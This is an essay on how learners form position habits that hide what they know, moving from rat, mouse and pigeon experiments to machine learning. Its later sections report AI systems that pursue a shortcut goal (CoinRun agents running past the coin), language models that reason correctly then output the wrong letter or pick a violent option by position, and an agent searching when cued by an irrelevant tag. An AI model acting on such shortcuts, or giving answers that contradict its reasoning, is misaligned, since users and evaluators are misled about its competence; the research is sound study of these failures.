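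An animal may also see or feel one side better than the other. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that a single curve relating choices to stimulus strength cannot separate biased perception from a biased decision, because both can shift the curve in the same way. To separate them, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, gave people the same task under two sets of instructions, which changed the response that went with each perception. If someone presses the left key too often because unclear stimuli look like the kind assigned to that key, the extra presses will move to the right key when the assignments are swapped, but if the person just prefers the left key, they will stay on the left.

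A one-sided strategy can also be accurate, as Liebana and colleagues found in mice that had learned mainly about patterns on one side. A mouse that relies on patterns on the right will choose left whenever a right-hand pattern is too faint to see. Its log b will indicate a preference for the left, even though its choices depend on the stimulus. Calculating accuracy separately for clear and faint patterns helps to identify such a mouse, because it makes few errors on either side when the patterns are clear.

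## Finding out whether the learner knows the rule behind the habit

A rat that goes left on every trial has a log d of zero, but it may still have learned that food is always behind the white card. Researchers cannot tell from its choices, because it goes left wherever the white card is. From 1929 until about 1950, psychologists argued over whether such a rat learns anything about the cards, and they devised an experiment to settle the question. Later researchers have looked for this kind of knowledge in running speed, unrewarded trials and brain activity.

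### The dispute over position habits

The psychologist Karl Lashley noticed that rats often chose correctly about half the time for many trials and then improved quickly. Before they improved, many kept to one side or alternated between sides. In 1929 he suggested that these habits were "attempted solutions". He thought the rat learned the correct association almost at once, and that its earlier practice and later errors played no part in that learning. He offered this only as an impression from training several hundred animals, because he knew of no objective way to record the behaviour.

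In 1932, Krechevsky looked for systematic responses in rats that had not yet solved a problem. The rats passed four choice points in a row, each with a difference in brightness and a high or low hurdle, and he examined every rat's record separately. He counted a response as systematic if it was at least three standard deviations from chance. In 40 choices between two sides, for example, a rat would have to choose one side at least 30 times. Before solving the problem, most rats responded systematically by position, alternation or some other pattern. Krechevsky concluded that a rat tries one solution after another, dropping each when it fails. This became known as the noncontinuity view, because on this account learning about the relevant stimulus begins only when the rat starts responding to it.

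Kenneth Spence agreed that the early choices were orderly but saw no need for "hypotheses". In 1936 he proposed that every reward strengthens the rat's tendency to approach both the side and the card it has just chosen, and that every failure weakens both tendencies. Goer (1954), in *Position Preference and Discrimination Learning*, sets out the assumptions. Each tendency has a strength s between 0 and 100, the strengths of a side and the card on it add together, and the rat approaches the larger total. A reward increases each strength by

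K e^(−(s − 50)²/2t²),

where K and t are constants for the individual learner. The increase is greatest when s is 50. A failure reduces each strength by an amount that rises in a straight line with s, so a strong habit loses more from a failure than a weak one.

Suppose K is 2, t is 20 and a failure subtracts 0.02s. A rat starts with a strong preference for the left side and no preference between the cards. Food is always behind the white card, which is on the left on odd-numbered trials and on the right on even-numbered ones.

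| Trials completed | Left side | Right side | White card | Black card | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 90.3 | 70.0 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.5 | 70.0 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 83.1 | 70.0 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 5 |

The rat has gone left ten times and its accuracy is still at chance, yet the white card is now 2.4 points stronger than the black one. The rat will consistently follow the cards only when this difference exceeds the difference in strength between the sides. Gradual learning can therefore produce a sudden rise in accuracy, so we cannot decide between the two views from the shape of the learning curve. Spence (1938), in *Gradual Versus Sudden Solutions to Discrimination Problems*, likewise denied that sudden jumps in an animal's learning curve are evidence of insight.

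Goer accepted that learning is continuous but found a weakness in this account of how the habit ends. Partial reinforcement helps maintain a response, so the wider theory Spence drew on implies that the rat should have kept choosing by side.

### Reversing the reward while the habit lasts

Spence also described an experiment that could separate the two views. The trainer changes which stimulus earns the reward before the animal shows any sign of having learned the first rule:

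1. While the animals still have a position habit, reward one group for approaching the black card and never for approaching the white one. Reward a control group on half of its approaches to each card.
2. After a fixed number of trials, make white the correct card for both groups.
3. Count the trials and errors each group needs to learn the new rule.

If a rat with a position habit learns nothing about the cards, both groups should learn equally fast. If it learns about the cards from every reward, the first group should be slower, because it starts with a preference for the wrong card.

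McCulloch and Pratt had already run a test of this kind in 1934, with rats that pulled in trays by a string. Johns (1960) recounts in *An experimental test of the Lashley hypothesis of selective attention* that rats that first found food in the lighter tray were slower to learn to pull in the heavier one. The more of this early training they had, the more errors they made later.

Krechevsky's own test, in 1938, gave a mixed result. His rats jumped from a stand towards one of two cards with black squares in horizontal or vertical rows. The control group was rewarded for choosing the horizontal card from the start. Two other groups were rewarded for choosing the vertical card for the first 20 or 40 trials, then for choosing the horizontal one. After the switch, the 20-trial group learned to choose the horizontal card in fewer trials than the controls, whereas the 40-trial group needed more.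 Krechevsky took the 20-trial result as support for his view and argued that 40 trials had been too many, because those rats had already begun responding to the patterns. Spence replied that the 40-trial result confirmed his own theory. He argued that the 20-trial rats had not yet learned to look at the part of the card that mattered, and that a stimulus cannot gain strength if the animal does not see it.

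Lashley objected that a rat's visual field covers more than 300 degrees, so the image of the card must have reached its eyes. In 1948 Ehrenfreund tested this with upright and inverted triangles. With the jumping platform at its usual height, rewarding the wrong triangle for 40 trials had no effect on later learning. When he raised the platform so that rats faced the centre of the card instead of its lower edge, the same training slowed their learning markedly. This supports Spence's reply. If a reversal doesn't slow learning, the reason may only be that the animals were not looking at the shapes.

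Punishment could also have hidden a disadvantage in Krechevsky's experiment, where a rat that chose wrongly bumped its nose and fell into a net. Blum and Blum (1949) suggested that rats that preferred the wrong card would jump at it harder and sooner, and so receive more punishment in less time. They could then lose a weak preference so quickly that they overtook the controls.

Spence's 1945 experiment comes closest to the original question. He first strengthened the rats' position habits in grey alleys, then introduced black and white ones. For 20 trials, the experimental group found food only with the colour that would later be wrong, while the controls found it half the time with each colour. After he trained both groups out of their position habits, the controls learned the black-white problem in fewer trials and with fewer errors. Ritchie and colleagues obtained similar results in 1950,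 according to Mullins. Goer points out that the test for losing the habit was weak, since a rat only had to choose the other side three times in a row. A rat choosing at random has a 1 in 8 chance of doing that on any three trials. But both groups had to pass the same test, so leftover habits are unlikely to explain the difference.

#### A second cue that the learner does not need

Related experiments tested what a rat learns about one cue when another already earns it every reward. In 1942 Lashley taught four rats to choose the larger of two circles. He then replaced the large circle with a large triangle for 200 trials, so that both size and shape indicated the correct choice. When he made the triangle and circle the same size, the rats showed no preference in 20 trials. Blum and Blum repeated the experiment with five rats, but also replaced the small circle with an inverted triangle. In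 the final test, four rats chose the upright triangle on all 20 trials and the fifth chose it on 19. Because the experiments used so few animals and different figures, they show only that a rat can learn about a cue it does not need.

Training with one stimulus at a time also gave conflicting results. Lashley and Wade (1946) found that reversing the value of a stimulus after such training made later learning easier, which neither theory predicts. Grice (1948) removed the punishment from the procedure. Ten of his rats made 200 rewarded responses to an 8 cm circle, and another ten did the same with a 5 cm circle. All of them then had to learn to choose the larger circle. The rats that had started with the larger circle learned more efficiently, as Spence's view predicts. Grice concluded that the effect of a reversal depends on details such as punishment, the spacing of trials and how obvious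 the stimuli are.

By 1950 most of the evidence favoured gradual learning, although Mullins doubts that anyone could have resolved the dispute in its original terms. Sutherland and Mackintosh later developed an attention theory that combines parts of both views. An animal attends more to whatever predicts reward, and it learns more about whatever it attends to. Early in training, a rat attends mainly to position, so it learns little about brightness. But brightness predicts food on every trial and position on only half of them, so the rat gradually shifts its attention to brightness. On this account, a position habit slows learning of the rule but does not stop it.

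A reversal experiment needs a control group and teaches some of the animals the wrong rule. It can show that rats with position habits learn about the stimulus on average, but a trainer needs another measure to find out whether a particular rat has done so.

### Running speed

An animal that does not choose by the stimulus may still approach one stimulus faster than another. In one experiment, 60 hooded rats found food at two brightnesses, but more at one than at the other. The six groups of ten rats received 2 and 1 pellets, 6 and 3, 12 and 6, 3 and 1, 6 and 2, or 9 and 3. Each day a rat had two trials on which it could choose and four forced trials on which only one brightness was available, for a total of 52 choice trials and 104 forced trials.

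All six groups developed strong position habits, and only the group with 2 and 1 pellets chose the larger reward more often. On forced trials, however, every group ran significantly faster to the brightness with more food. The rats had therefore learned which brightness was better, even though most of them did not choose by brightness. Rats with a position habit also lost fairly little food. If the larger reward was equally often on each side, a rat that always went to one side collected 75% of the pellets it could have earned in the 2:1 groups and 67% in the 3:1 groups.

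An animal can also show a preference in its choices but not in its running speed. Sixteen of the rats had 84 more trials, with rewards of 6 pellets and 1 pellet. Those that had shown no preference for the larger reward began to develop one. Others had already been choosing the larger reward without running faster to it, and they now began to run faster to it than to the smaller one.

A trainer who uses this measure should pair the larger reward with the lighter stimulus for half the animals and with the darker one for the rest. Otherwise a natural preference for dark places could look like knowledge of the rule. Also, running faster to white shows only that the rat expects more food there. A rat could expect this and still not compare the two stimuli when both are available.

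### Trials without reward

Another method is to withhold the reward for a short block of trials and see whether the animal's choices change. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) trained 14 mice to lick a tube for water after one tone, the target, and not after another, the foil. A mouse with a fixed response of licking after every tone would still get all the water. On most days, the researchers removed the tube for 20 to 40 probe trials in the middle of the session.

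Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the mice licked after 96% of targets and 82% of foils when water was available. Without the tube, they licked after 93% of targets and only 19% of foils. When the tube returned, they again licked after most foils. In seven mice followed throughout training, choices on probe trials reached expert level after about 1,800 trials, compared with 4,700 for rewarded trials.

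Less willingness to lick cannot explain this difference. If the mice had told the tones apart no better than before and had simply become less willing to lick, signal detection theory predicts that when licking fell to 19% for foils, it would have fallen to about 48% for targets. The probe procedure alone does not make mice appear to know the rule either. In the first 500 trials, the mice licked much less without the tube, but d′ was only 0.3.

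Removing the tube also removes what might tempt a mouse to lick, so Kuchibhotla and colleagues ran a version in which mice pressed a lever and the tube appeared only to deliver water. On probe trials, responses to the foil still fell from 80% to 38%, while responses to the target fell only from 95% to 87%. Six rats that had learned when food would arrive in a cup also distinguished the signals better without food, as did two ferrets in a task with clicks. In a task where one signal warned of a shock, rats became more active after the safe signal when the researchers omitted the shocks, so the improvement on probe trials does not depend on animals doing less.

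#### Zhu and Kuchibhotla's two-choice task

Licking after every tone is a fixed response but not a position habit. Ziyi Zhu and Kishore Kuchibhotla (2024) used the method in a task where a position habit loses the animal half of its reward. According to Popular Science's *Lab mice might be doing their own experiments*, 13 thirsty mice had to turn a wheel one way after one tone and the other way after a second tone. A correct turn earned water and a wrong one earned nothing.

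Most of the mice's errors during learning came from favouring one direction, according to the paper's summary in Neuroscience News' *Mice Strategize*. The favoured direction changed over tens to hundreds of trials, with unbiased periods in between, and the mice moved faster while they were biased. During short unrewarded blocks early in training, the mice became more accurate and less biased. Even expert mice had brief biased periods on rewarded trials.

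The rise in accuracy is the important result. A mouse that has been turning left and stops getting water might start turning right, as the rats in Gruber and Thapa's experiment switched sides after a loss. That would reduce its bias, but its accuracy on a balanced series can rise only if its turns follow the tones.

An earlier conference abstract, *Dynamic and structured action bias masks learned task contingencies early in learning* (2022), describes the same pattern in a balanced two-choice task with sounds. Accuracy was high on probe trials while still near chance on rewarded ones. The researchers fitted a regression model to the choices, then removed the terms for directional bias and for earlier choices and rewards. This raised the model's accuracy enough to close the gap between rewarded and probe trials. Directional bias accounted for more of the gap than earlier choices and rewards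 did.

### Exploration or something simpler

Zhu and Kuchibhotla suggest that the mice were exploring. In their account, a mouse turns one way for a while to see what happens, then tries the other way, and when an expected reward fails to arrive, it uses what it knows to check whether the rule has changed. Kuchibhotla concedes that it is hard to say animals make hypotheses. The idea resembles Krechevsky's, but in his account rats tried out positions before they had learned anything about the correct stimulus, while these mice kept favouring one direction after they had learned what the tones meant.

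Exploration of this kind could be informative, because a mouse that turns left for both tones and then right for both sees all four combinations of tone and turn, while one that always answers correctly sees only two. But each combination always had the same outcome, so a few trials of each would have been enough. Biased periods of a hundred trials or more are therefore hard to justify as exploration, unless the mouse expects the rule to change.

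A simpler possibility is that the mice are saving effort. Biased choices were faster, and the conference abstract describes them as less deliberative. A mouse that turns left without attending to the tone still gets water half the time. When the water stops, ignoring the tone no longer earns anything, and the mouse may start listening again. This would produce the same improvement on probe trials without any exploration.

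Brian Sweis, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, suggested to Popular Science that mice might change direction because their front legs tire. When the researchers played some mice only the tone for their preferred direction, these mice spent more periods turning the other way, which could not earn them a reward. Saving effort does not easily explain this result, but exploration does, and so does fatigue, because the mice had been repeating the same movement.

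Alertness also changes during a session. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024) found that mice performed best when pupil size and movement were moderate and steady. This is a correlation and does not show that alertness causes the improvement. An unexpected loss of reward could plausibly change an animal's alertness.

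A bias can also be a sensible response to the task. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* reports an experiment in which the more common side changed from block to block. The mice tended to use strategies biased towards the more common side in each block, and they performed well even while disengaged. Zhu and Kuchibhotla's mice had no such blocks, but they could not have known that in advance.

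*Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* provides evidence that rodents will give up reward in order to learn. The rats' strategies came close to maximising total reward over the whole of training. This makes exploration more plausible in general, but the paper's theory links faster learning to more exposure to the stimulus, and mice that respond faster and ignore the tone are doing something rather different.

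In all of these explanations, the mice knew what the tones meant. The explanations differ only in why the mice did not use that knowledge, and experiments could separate them. If fatigue is responsible, a lighter wheel should lengthen the biased periods. If the mice are saving effort, increasing the penalty for errors should shorten the biased periods. If they are exploring, biased periods should become more common after the trainer changes the rule and less common when the rule has stayed the same for a long time.

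#### Recordings from the auditory cortex

The same laboratory has since looked for the moment of learning by recording neurons in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, while mice learned to lick after one tone and not another (Drieu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*). *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (OneNeuro Initiative, 2025) reports that neural activity showed learning within 20 to 40 trials, although the mice kept making errors long afterwards. Kuchibhotla said the team could tell from the activity whether a mouse was making a mistake or trying the other option.

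The early neural change is further evidence that learning can occur long before correct choices. But mice may not yet be able to act on the rule when the change occurs. In the 2019 experiment, mice showed almost no discrimination on probe trials during the first 500 trials, whereas in the later study the cortex changed within 20 to 40 trials. The two experiments used different mice, so the comparison is only suggestive. A signal that distinguishes two kinds of error also doesn't establish that one kind is deliberate.

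### What a trainer should conclude

For an individual animal, a short unrewarded block is the most practical test. The trainer should run it mid-session, while the animal is still working, and make each side correct equally often, in an order that simple alternation can't match. In a block of 40 trials, 27 correct choices are enough for p < 0.05. Accuracy should also be above 50% on each side, or at least differ clearly from what the animal's side preference would produce.

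| Result | What the trainer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a balanced unrewarded block is well above chance | The animal knows the rule, or a cue that always goes with it |
| Bias falls on unrewarded trials but accuracy stays at half | Open: the animal may only be switching sides |
| The animal runs faster to the better stimulus on forced trials | It has learned which stimulus is worth more, but may not be able to choose by it |
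| Reversal slows learning compared with a control group | The group had learned something about the stimulus |
| Reversal does not slow learning | Open: the animals may not have looked at the stimulus, or punishment may have hidden the cost |
| Accuracy on unrewarded trials stays at chance | Open: the animal may not know the rule, or may have stopped trying |

Poor choices are weak evidence of ignorance in machines too, because a language model can reason to the right answer and then give the wrong letter.

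An animal that fails an unrewarded block should get another one after more training, because mice that failed in their first 500 trials passed easily by trial 2,000. The trainer should keep these blocks short and infrequent, because an animal that learns that correct choices no longer earn anything may stop responding. The trainer then couldn't tell from a later failure whether the animal knows the rule.

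## Testing with trials on which the habit and the rule disagree

If the white card hangs on the left in every training trial, colour and side are confounded, and the rat's choices cannot show which one it has learned. Unrewarded trials with the card still on the left would not help, because the rat would go left in either case. The experimenter has to hang the white card on the right and see whether the rat follows it or still goes left.

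### Building a conflict trial

A conflict trial is a probe trial on which the habit and the intended rule call for different choices. Suppose a rat has learned either to go left or to choose the white card, and does what it learned on 90% of trials. In training, the white card is on the left, so the rat chooses left with probability 0.9 in either case, and even a thousand such choices favour neither explanation. On a conflict trial, the white card is on the right, and the rat chooses it with probability 0.9 if it learned the colour and 0.1 if it learned the side. Each choice of the white card therefore multiplies the odds in favour of colour by nine, and five in a row multiply them by about 59,000.

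A learner may also follow the rule on some trials and the habit on others. In that case, five trials are too few to estimate how often it does each, and the tester needs about 50 to detect a 70% tendency reliably.

Putting the correct answer in a random position turns only some trials into conflict trials. The answer still falls in the trained position half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. A learner that always picks the trained position therefore scores 50% or 25% overall but 0% on conflict trials, so the tester should report accuracy on conflict trials separately. The other trials are still useful, because a rat that had merely switched sides would pass a test in which the white card always hung on the right.

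Conflict trials should otherwise match the training trials. If the experimenter moves the white card and also changes the lighting, a wrong choice may be a response to the lighting. A rat that finds food behind the white card on the right can also learn to choose by colour during the test. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving conflict trials unrewarded and scattering a few of them among ordinary trials. With a language model, the tester stops updating the weights.

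### Animals that learn the place along with the stimulus

In a matching-to-sample task, an animal sees a sample and earns food by choosing whichever of two other stimuli matches it. The usual apparatus has three keys in a row, with the sample on the middle key and the choices on either side. Because the correct choice appears equally often on the left and right, an animal that always chooses the same side earns only half the food. But the sample is always on the middle key, so performance in training doesn't show whether the animal has learned to match wherever the stimuli appear.

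Iversen (1997), in *Matching-to-sample Performance in Rats*, tested this with three rats that had learned to match steady and blinking lights. *Acquisition of Matching-to-Sample Performance in Rats Using Visual Stimuli on Nose Keys* describes the original training of three rats, probably the same ones, which reached 80% correct in about 25 sessions and at least 90% after about 50. When Iversen let the sample appear on any of the three keys, the rats still matched correctly if it was in the middle, but if it was on a side key, their choices no longer depended on it. After he trained them with the sample always on the left, they could match samples on the left and in the middle, but still not on the right.

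Pigeons behaved similarly. In *Control by Sample Location in Pigeons' Matching to Sample*, Lionello and Urcuioli (1998) trained birds to match lines or colours while the sample appeared on the middle key, then moved the sample among the three keys. The birds made most of their errors when the sample was on a side key. Urcuioli (2015) reports in *A successful search for symmetry (and other derived relations)* that moving the line samples to the sides reduced accuracy almost to chance.

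In another experiment, Lionello and Urcuioli first gave the birds practice at matching samples in any position, then trained them on new stimuli with the sample in the middle. When the new samples moved to a side key, the birds did well if the matching choice was in the middle and worse than chance if it was on the far side. A bird that always pecked the middle key on these trials would be right only when the match was there, or 50% of the time. Judging by the average alone, the birds would have seemed to be guessing, but the results for each position suggest that they preferred the middle key.

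Practice with a moving sample did help the birds when it used the same stimuli as the test. Urcuioli describes a later experiment in which the sample appeared on the left key in half the trials and on the right key in the rest. When it first appeared in the middle, the pigeons were correct on about 80% of trials, compared with 93% in the trained positions. Iversen's rats had also learned two positions, but one after the other, and their untrained position was at the end of the row.

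*Location as a feature in pigeons' recognition of visual objects* offers an explanation for these failures. Pigeons in that study tended to tell pictures apart better when each picture always appeared in one place than when it appeared in two. The paper concludes that a pigeon treats location as one of the features that define an image and has to learn to ignore it.

#### Confounding in part of a task

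Training can confound position with the intended rule for one stimulus but not for another. A matching task with two samples and two possible sides for the correct choice has four arrangements. Kamil and Sacks (1972), in *Three-configuration matching-to-sample in the pigeon*, trained birds on only three of them, so one sample always had its match on the same side, while the other had its match on either side. If the match for red was always on the left, a bird could earn food after a red sample by following either "peck left" or "peck red", but after a green sample it had to use colour.

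When the birds were given all four arrangements, they seemed to choose by position after one sample and by colour after the other. A bird that did this perfectly would be right on three of the four arrangements, scoring 75%. It would have learned half of the task completely and used a position habit for the other half, but a trainer might mistake its score for moderate knowledge of matching.

#### Movements tied to a place

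Rats that use tools may also learn a movement that works from one spot. *Tool manipulation by rats (Rattus norvegicus) according to the position of food* tested rats that had learned to obtain food with a rake. The researchers put the rake in the centre of a board and the food to its left or right, so that the rats had to choose which way to move it. Success fell significantly in both strains, with four rats in each.

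The rats may have moved the rake in the right direction but too clumsily to reach the food, so a fall in success doesn't show that they ignored the food's new place. *Rats’ (Rattus norvegicus) tool manipulation ability exceeds simple patterned behavior* therefore reports the direction of movement separately from success. Average success dropped again, but three of the eight rats moved the rake towards the food significantly more often than away from it. Their performance did not improve during the session, so they probably didn't learn the direction from the test.

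An animal's choice may also depend only partly on location. In *Generalization of Object Localization From Whiskers to Other Body Parts*, rats compared the positions of two poles, one of them a reference pole at a fixed distance from the entrance. The researchers then varied that distance but left the gap between the poles at 17 mm. All three rats tested did worse in the next two sessions, so they had been using where the poles stood as well as how far apart they were.

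### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known machine learning example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

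Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue a goal that no longer matches the reward. They counted it separately from failures of skill, in which the agent died or got stuck. A single success rate would not distinguish an agent that could not cross the level from one that crossed it perfectly and missed the coin. In the rake experiment, it would likewise not have distinguished clumsiness from moving the wrong way.

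An agent can also collect the coin without looking for it, because the coin lies in its path. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by counting how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. In the version of the test in *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points could have come from avoiding monsters and lava better, so the result does not show that the trained agent had partly learned the right goal.

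Moving the coin showed that the agents were not following it, but they might have been either moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or return to it, while an agent moving right should keep going. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through.

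The agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to its estimates. The two components had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same rewards, so anyone who inspected the critic to predict the agent's behavior would have been wrong.

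#### How many exceptions the training needs

The obstacles in the agents' training levels varied widely, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the original failure, then spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level. An agent trained on these levels could find coins anywhere, even far outside that fifth.

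A small amount of variation in training doesn't always remove the habit. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. These agents continued to use location until the region was quite large. A trainer therefore can't assume that 2% of exceptions will be enough, and has to repeat the conflict test after changing the training.

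### Language models trained with every answer at A

Mishra and colleagues applied the same test to language models. They turned grade-school maths problems into 1,266 four-option training questions, with wrong options based on common mistakes. They made two versions of the training set, one with the correct answer always at A and one with it shuffled among the four letters. The questions and options were otherwise identical, so any difference between the resulting models should come from where the correct answer was placed.

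They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through three stages of GRPO, answering first with only a letter, then with a letter followed by reasoning, and finally with reasoning followed by a letter. The program rewarded the correct letter and the required format, but not the quality of the reasoning or its agreement with the letter. After training, the models answered 135 new questions with the correct answers in shuffled positions.

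After the confounded training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A on 94% of these questions and its accuracy was 0.31. Without that training, it chose A on 26% and its accuracy was 0.82. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 0.26 after confounded training, compared with 33% and 0.67 after shuffled training. Comparisons like this need the shuffled version as a control because some models favour a letter before any such training.

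A position habit can account for almost all of Llama's lost accuracy. Suppose the model answers A regardless of the question on a share h of the items and behaves as before on the rest. Then its rate of choosing A is

h + 0.26(1 − h) = 0.94,

which gives h = 0.92. If A is correct on a quarter of the items, the expected accuracy is

0.92 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.82 = 0.30,

almost exactly what the researchers observed. The calculation doesn't show that the model could still do the maths. If it had guessed on the other 8% of items, its expected accuracy would have been 0.25, and the standard error for a single run of 135 questions is 0.04. An accuracy of 0.31 is compatible with either.

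#### Why some models resisted

The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely defaulted to A. But Llama 3.1-8B, also one of the larger models tested, developed a strong habit, so size alone did not determine whether a model developed one. The habit also appeared at different times in different models and in different runs of the same model.

GRPO may be part of the explanation, because its correctness reward changes the policy only when the group of answers to a question includes both right and wrong ones. With eight answers per question, a model that is right 67% of the time produces a mixed group on 96% of questions, and one that is right 95% of the time does so on 34%. A model that can already solve the problems therefore gets fewer updates that favour A. But Llama 3.1-8B could solve most of them and still developed the habit. The first stage of training may have contributed,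 because it rewarded letters given without written reasoning, and even a capable model would have made more mistakes that way. This is a guess, since Mishra and colleagues did not compare their three stages with training that began with reasoning.

#### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter

In one test question, juice box B costs $5 more than box A, box C costs $7 more than box A, and the task is to find how much more C costs than B. The confounded version of Qwen2.5-3B worked out both prices and subtracted them to get $2, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was $3.

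Mishra and colleagues used two methods to measure how often this happened. A program extracted the last number in the reasoning and compared it with the correct answer, and another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of all test questions on which the reasoning was right but the letter was wrong, averaged over training runs.

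| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, A always correct | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, A always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

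A model that always answers A is wrong on about three quarters of shuffled questions, so its mismatch rate can't go much above 75%. The judge's rate of 65.9% for Qwen2.5-3B implies that the model reasoned correctly on nearly nine in ten of the questions it got wrong. The number check gives a much lower rate, 19.3%, but it misses correct reasoning that ends with some other number. The judge, on the other hand, may accept flawed reasoning as correct. For Gemma 3-1B, it reported mismatches on 31.1% of questions even after shuffled training, and on slightly fewer after confounded training. It is safest to compare the two kinds of training using the same measure, and for Qwen2.5-3B both measures give a much higher rate after confounded training.

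A model can have few mismatches because it mostly chooses the right letter, as Qwen2.5-14B did, or because it can't do the maths and seldom reaches the right number. The mismatch figure is therefore informative only alongside accuracy and the rate of choosing A. A model that has low accuracy, often chooses A and often reasons correctly has a position habit but can still solve the problems.

#### Spread to other subjects

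The habit also appeared on questions unlike those in training. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with ten each from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. After confounded training, three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72–80% of the questions, compared with 24–32% after shuffled training. For Qwen2.5-3B, with one run, the rates were 82% and 34%. With only 50 questions, the standard error is up to 7 percentage points, so the large increases are credible but the small differences between models are not.

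In another test, unrelated to mathematics, the model had to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. With the killing option at A, the confounded Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples. This could mean that training had made the model more willing to endorse violence, or that the model favored A regardless of content, so the researchers swapped the two options without changing their wording.

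| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chose killing when it was at A | Chose killing when it was at B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 0% |
| Shuffled training | 4% | 0% |
| A always correct | 84% | 0% |
| A always correct, then 200 steps of shuffled training | 70% | 0% |

If the model had preferred the harmful option, it would have kept choosing it after it moved to B. The drop from 84% to 0% shows that the model was choosing the position. The 0% isn't evidence of good judgement, because always answering A selects honest work when the options are swapped. If the researchers had tested only one order, they would have wrongly concluded that the model preferred the harmful option or, with the order swapped, that it preferred honest work.

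The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-3B, which chose the killing option in 26% of samples when it was at A, up from 4%. Most of the larger models stayed near zero. The test was a single question sampled 50 times, so the narrow uncertainty range around the 84% applies only to that question, and another question might give a very different result.

#### After 200 more training steps

Mishra and colleagues then trained the confounded models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. Some models almost completely lost the habit on maths questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of questions on which the judge found correct reasoning but the wrong letter fell from 65.9% to 0.7%. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved less, from 42.7% to 25.4%, and its results varied widely between runs.

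The habit persisted more outside maths. Two of the three recovered runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no less often than before the extra training. Two recovered runs of Llama 3.2-3B did so on 76% and 72%. A developer who tested only maths could therefore wrongly conclude that the habit had gone. Mishra and colleagues tried only one length and kind of recovery training, so their results don't show whether more steps, or shuffled questions from several subjects, would have removed the habit.

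All of this came from training data in which every label was correct. A developer checking the questions one by one would find nothing to fix, because the fault lies only in the pattern across questions. Counting how often each letter is correct would reveal the pattern, but a subtler confound might not be obvious. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme confound, and they note that weaker ones may have different effects.

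### When the shortcut costs nothing

A model that always answers A loses accuracy when someone shuffles the options. Other shortcuts leave the final answer correct, so a conflict test has to examine the learner's actions as well as its score. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that could search the web or run Python code. Its training set contained 500 factual questions, for which searching helped, and 500 maths questions, for which code was more useful. The researchers attached an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions and none of the maths ones, so during training the tag appeared exactly where searching was useful.

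The test gave the agent each maths question twice, once with the tag and once without. The measure was

extra searches = search rate with the tag − search rate without it.

Because the question is the same with and without the tag, a large difference must come from the tag. In the strongest case, the tag was a line that looked like a reference to a web index. On grade-school maths problems, the agent searched on 40.1% of tagged questions and 0.9% of untagged ones, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. An agent trained without the tag showed a difference of only 1.4 points on the same test. The tagged agent still answered 83.0% of the tagged questions and 84.4% of the untagged ones correctly, so accuracy alone would barely have revealed the shortcut.

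#### Only the tool the agent had learned to use

When Yang and colleagues put code-related tags on the maths questions instead, the agent ran little additional unnecessary code on factual questions. The differences were about as large in agents trained without the tags. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a tag can trigger a tool only after the agent has learned to use that tool well.

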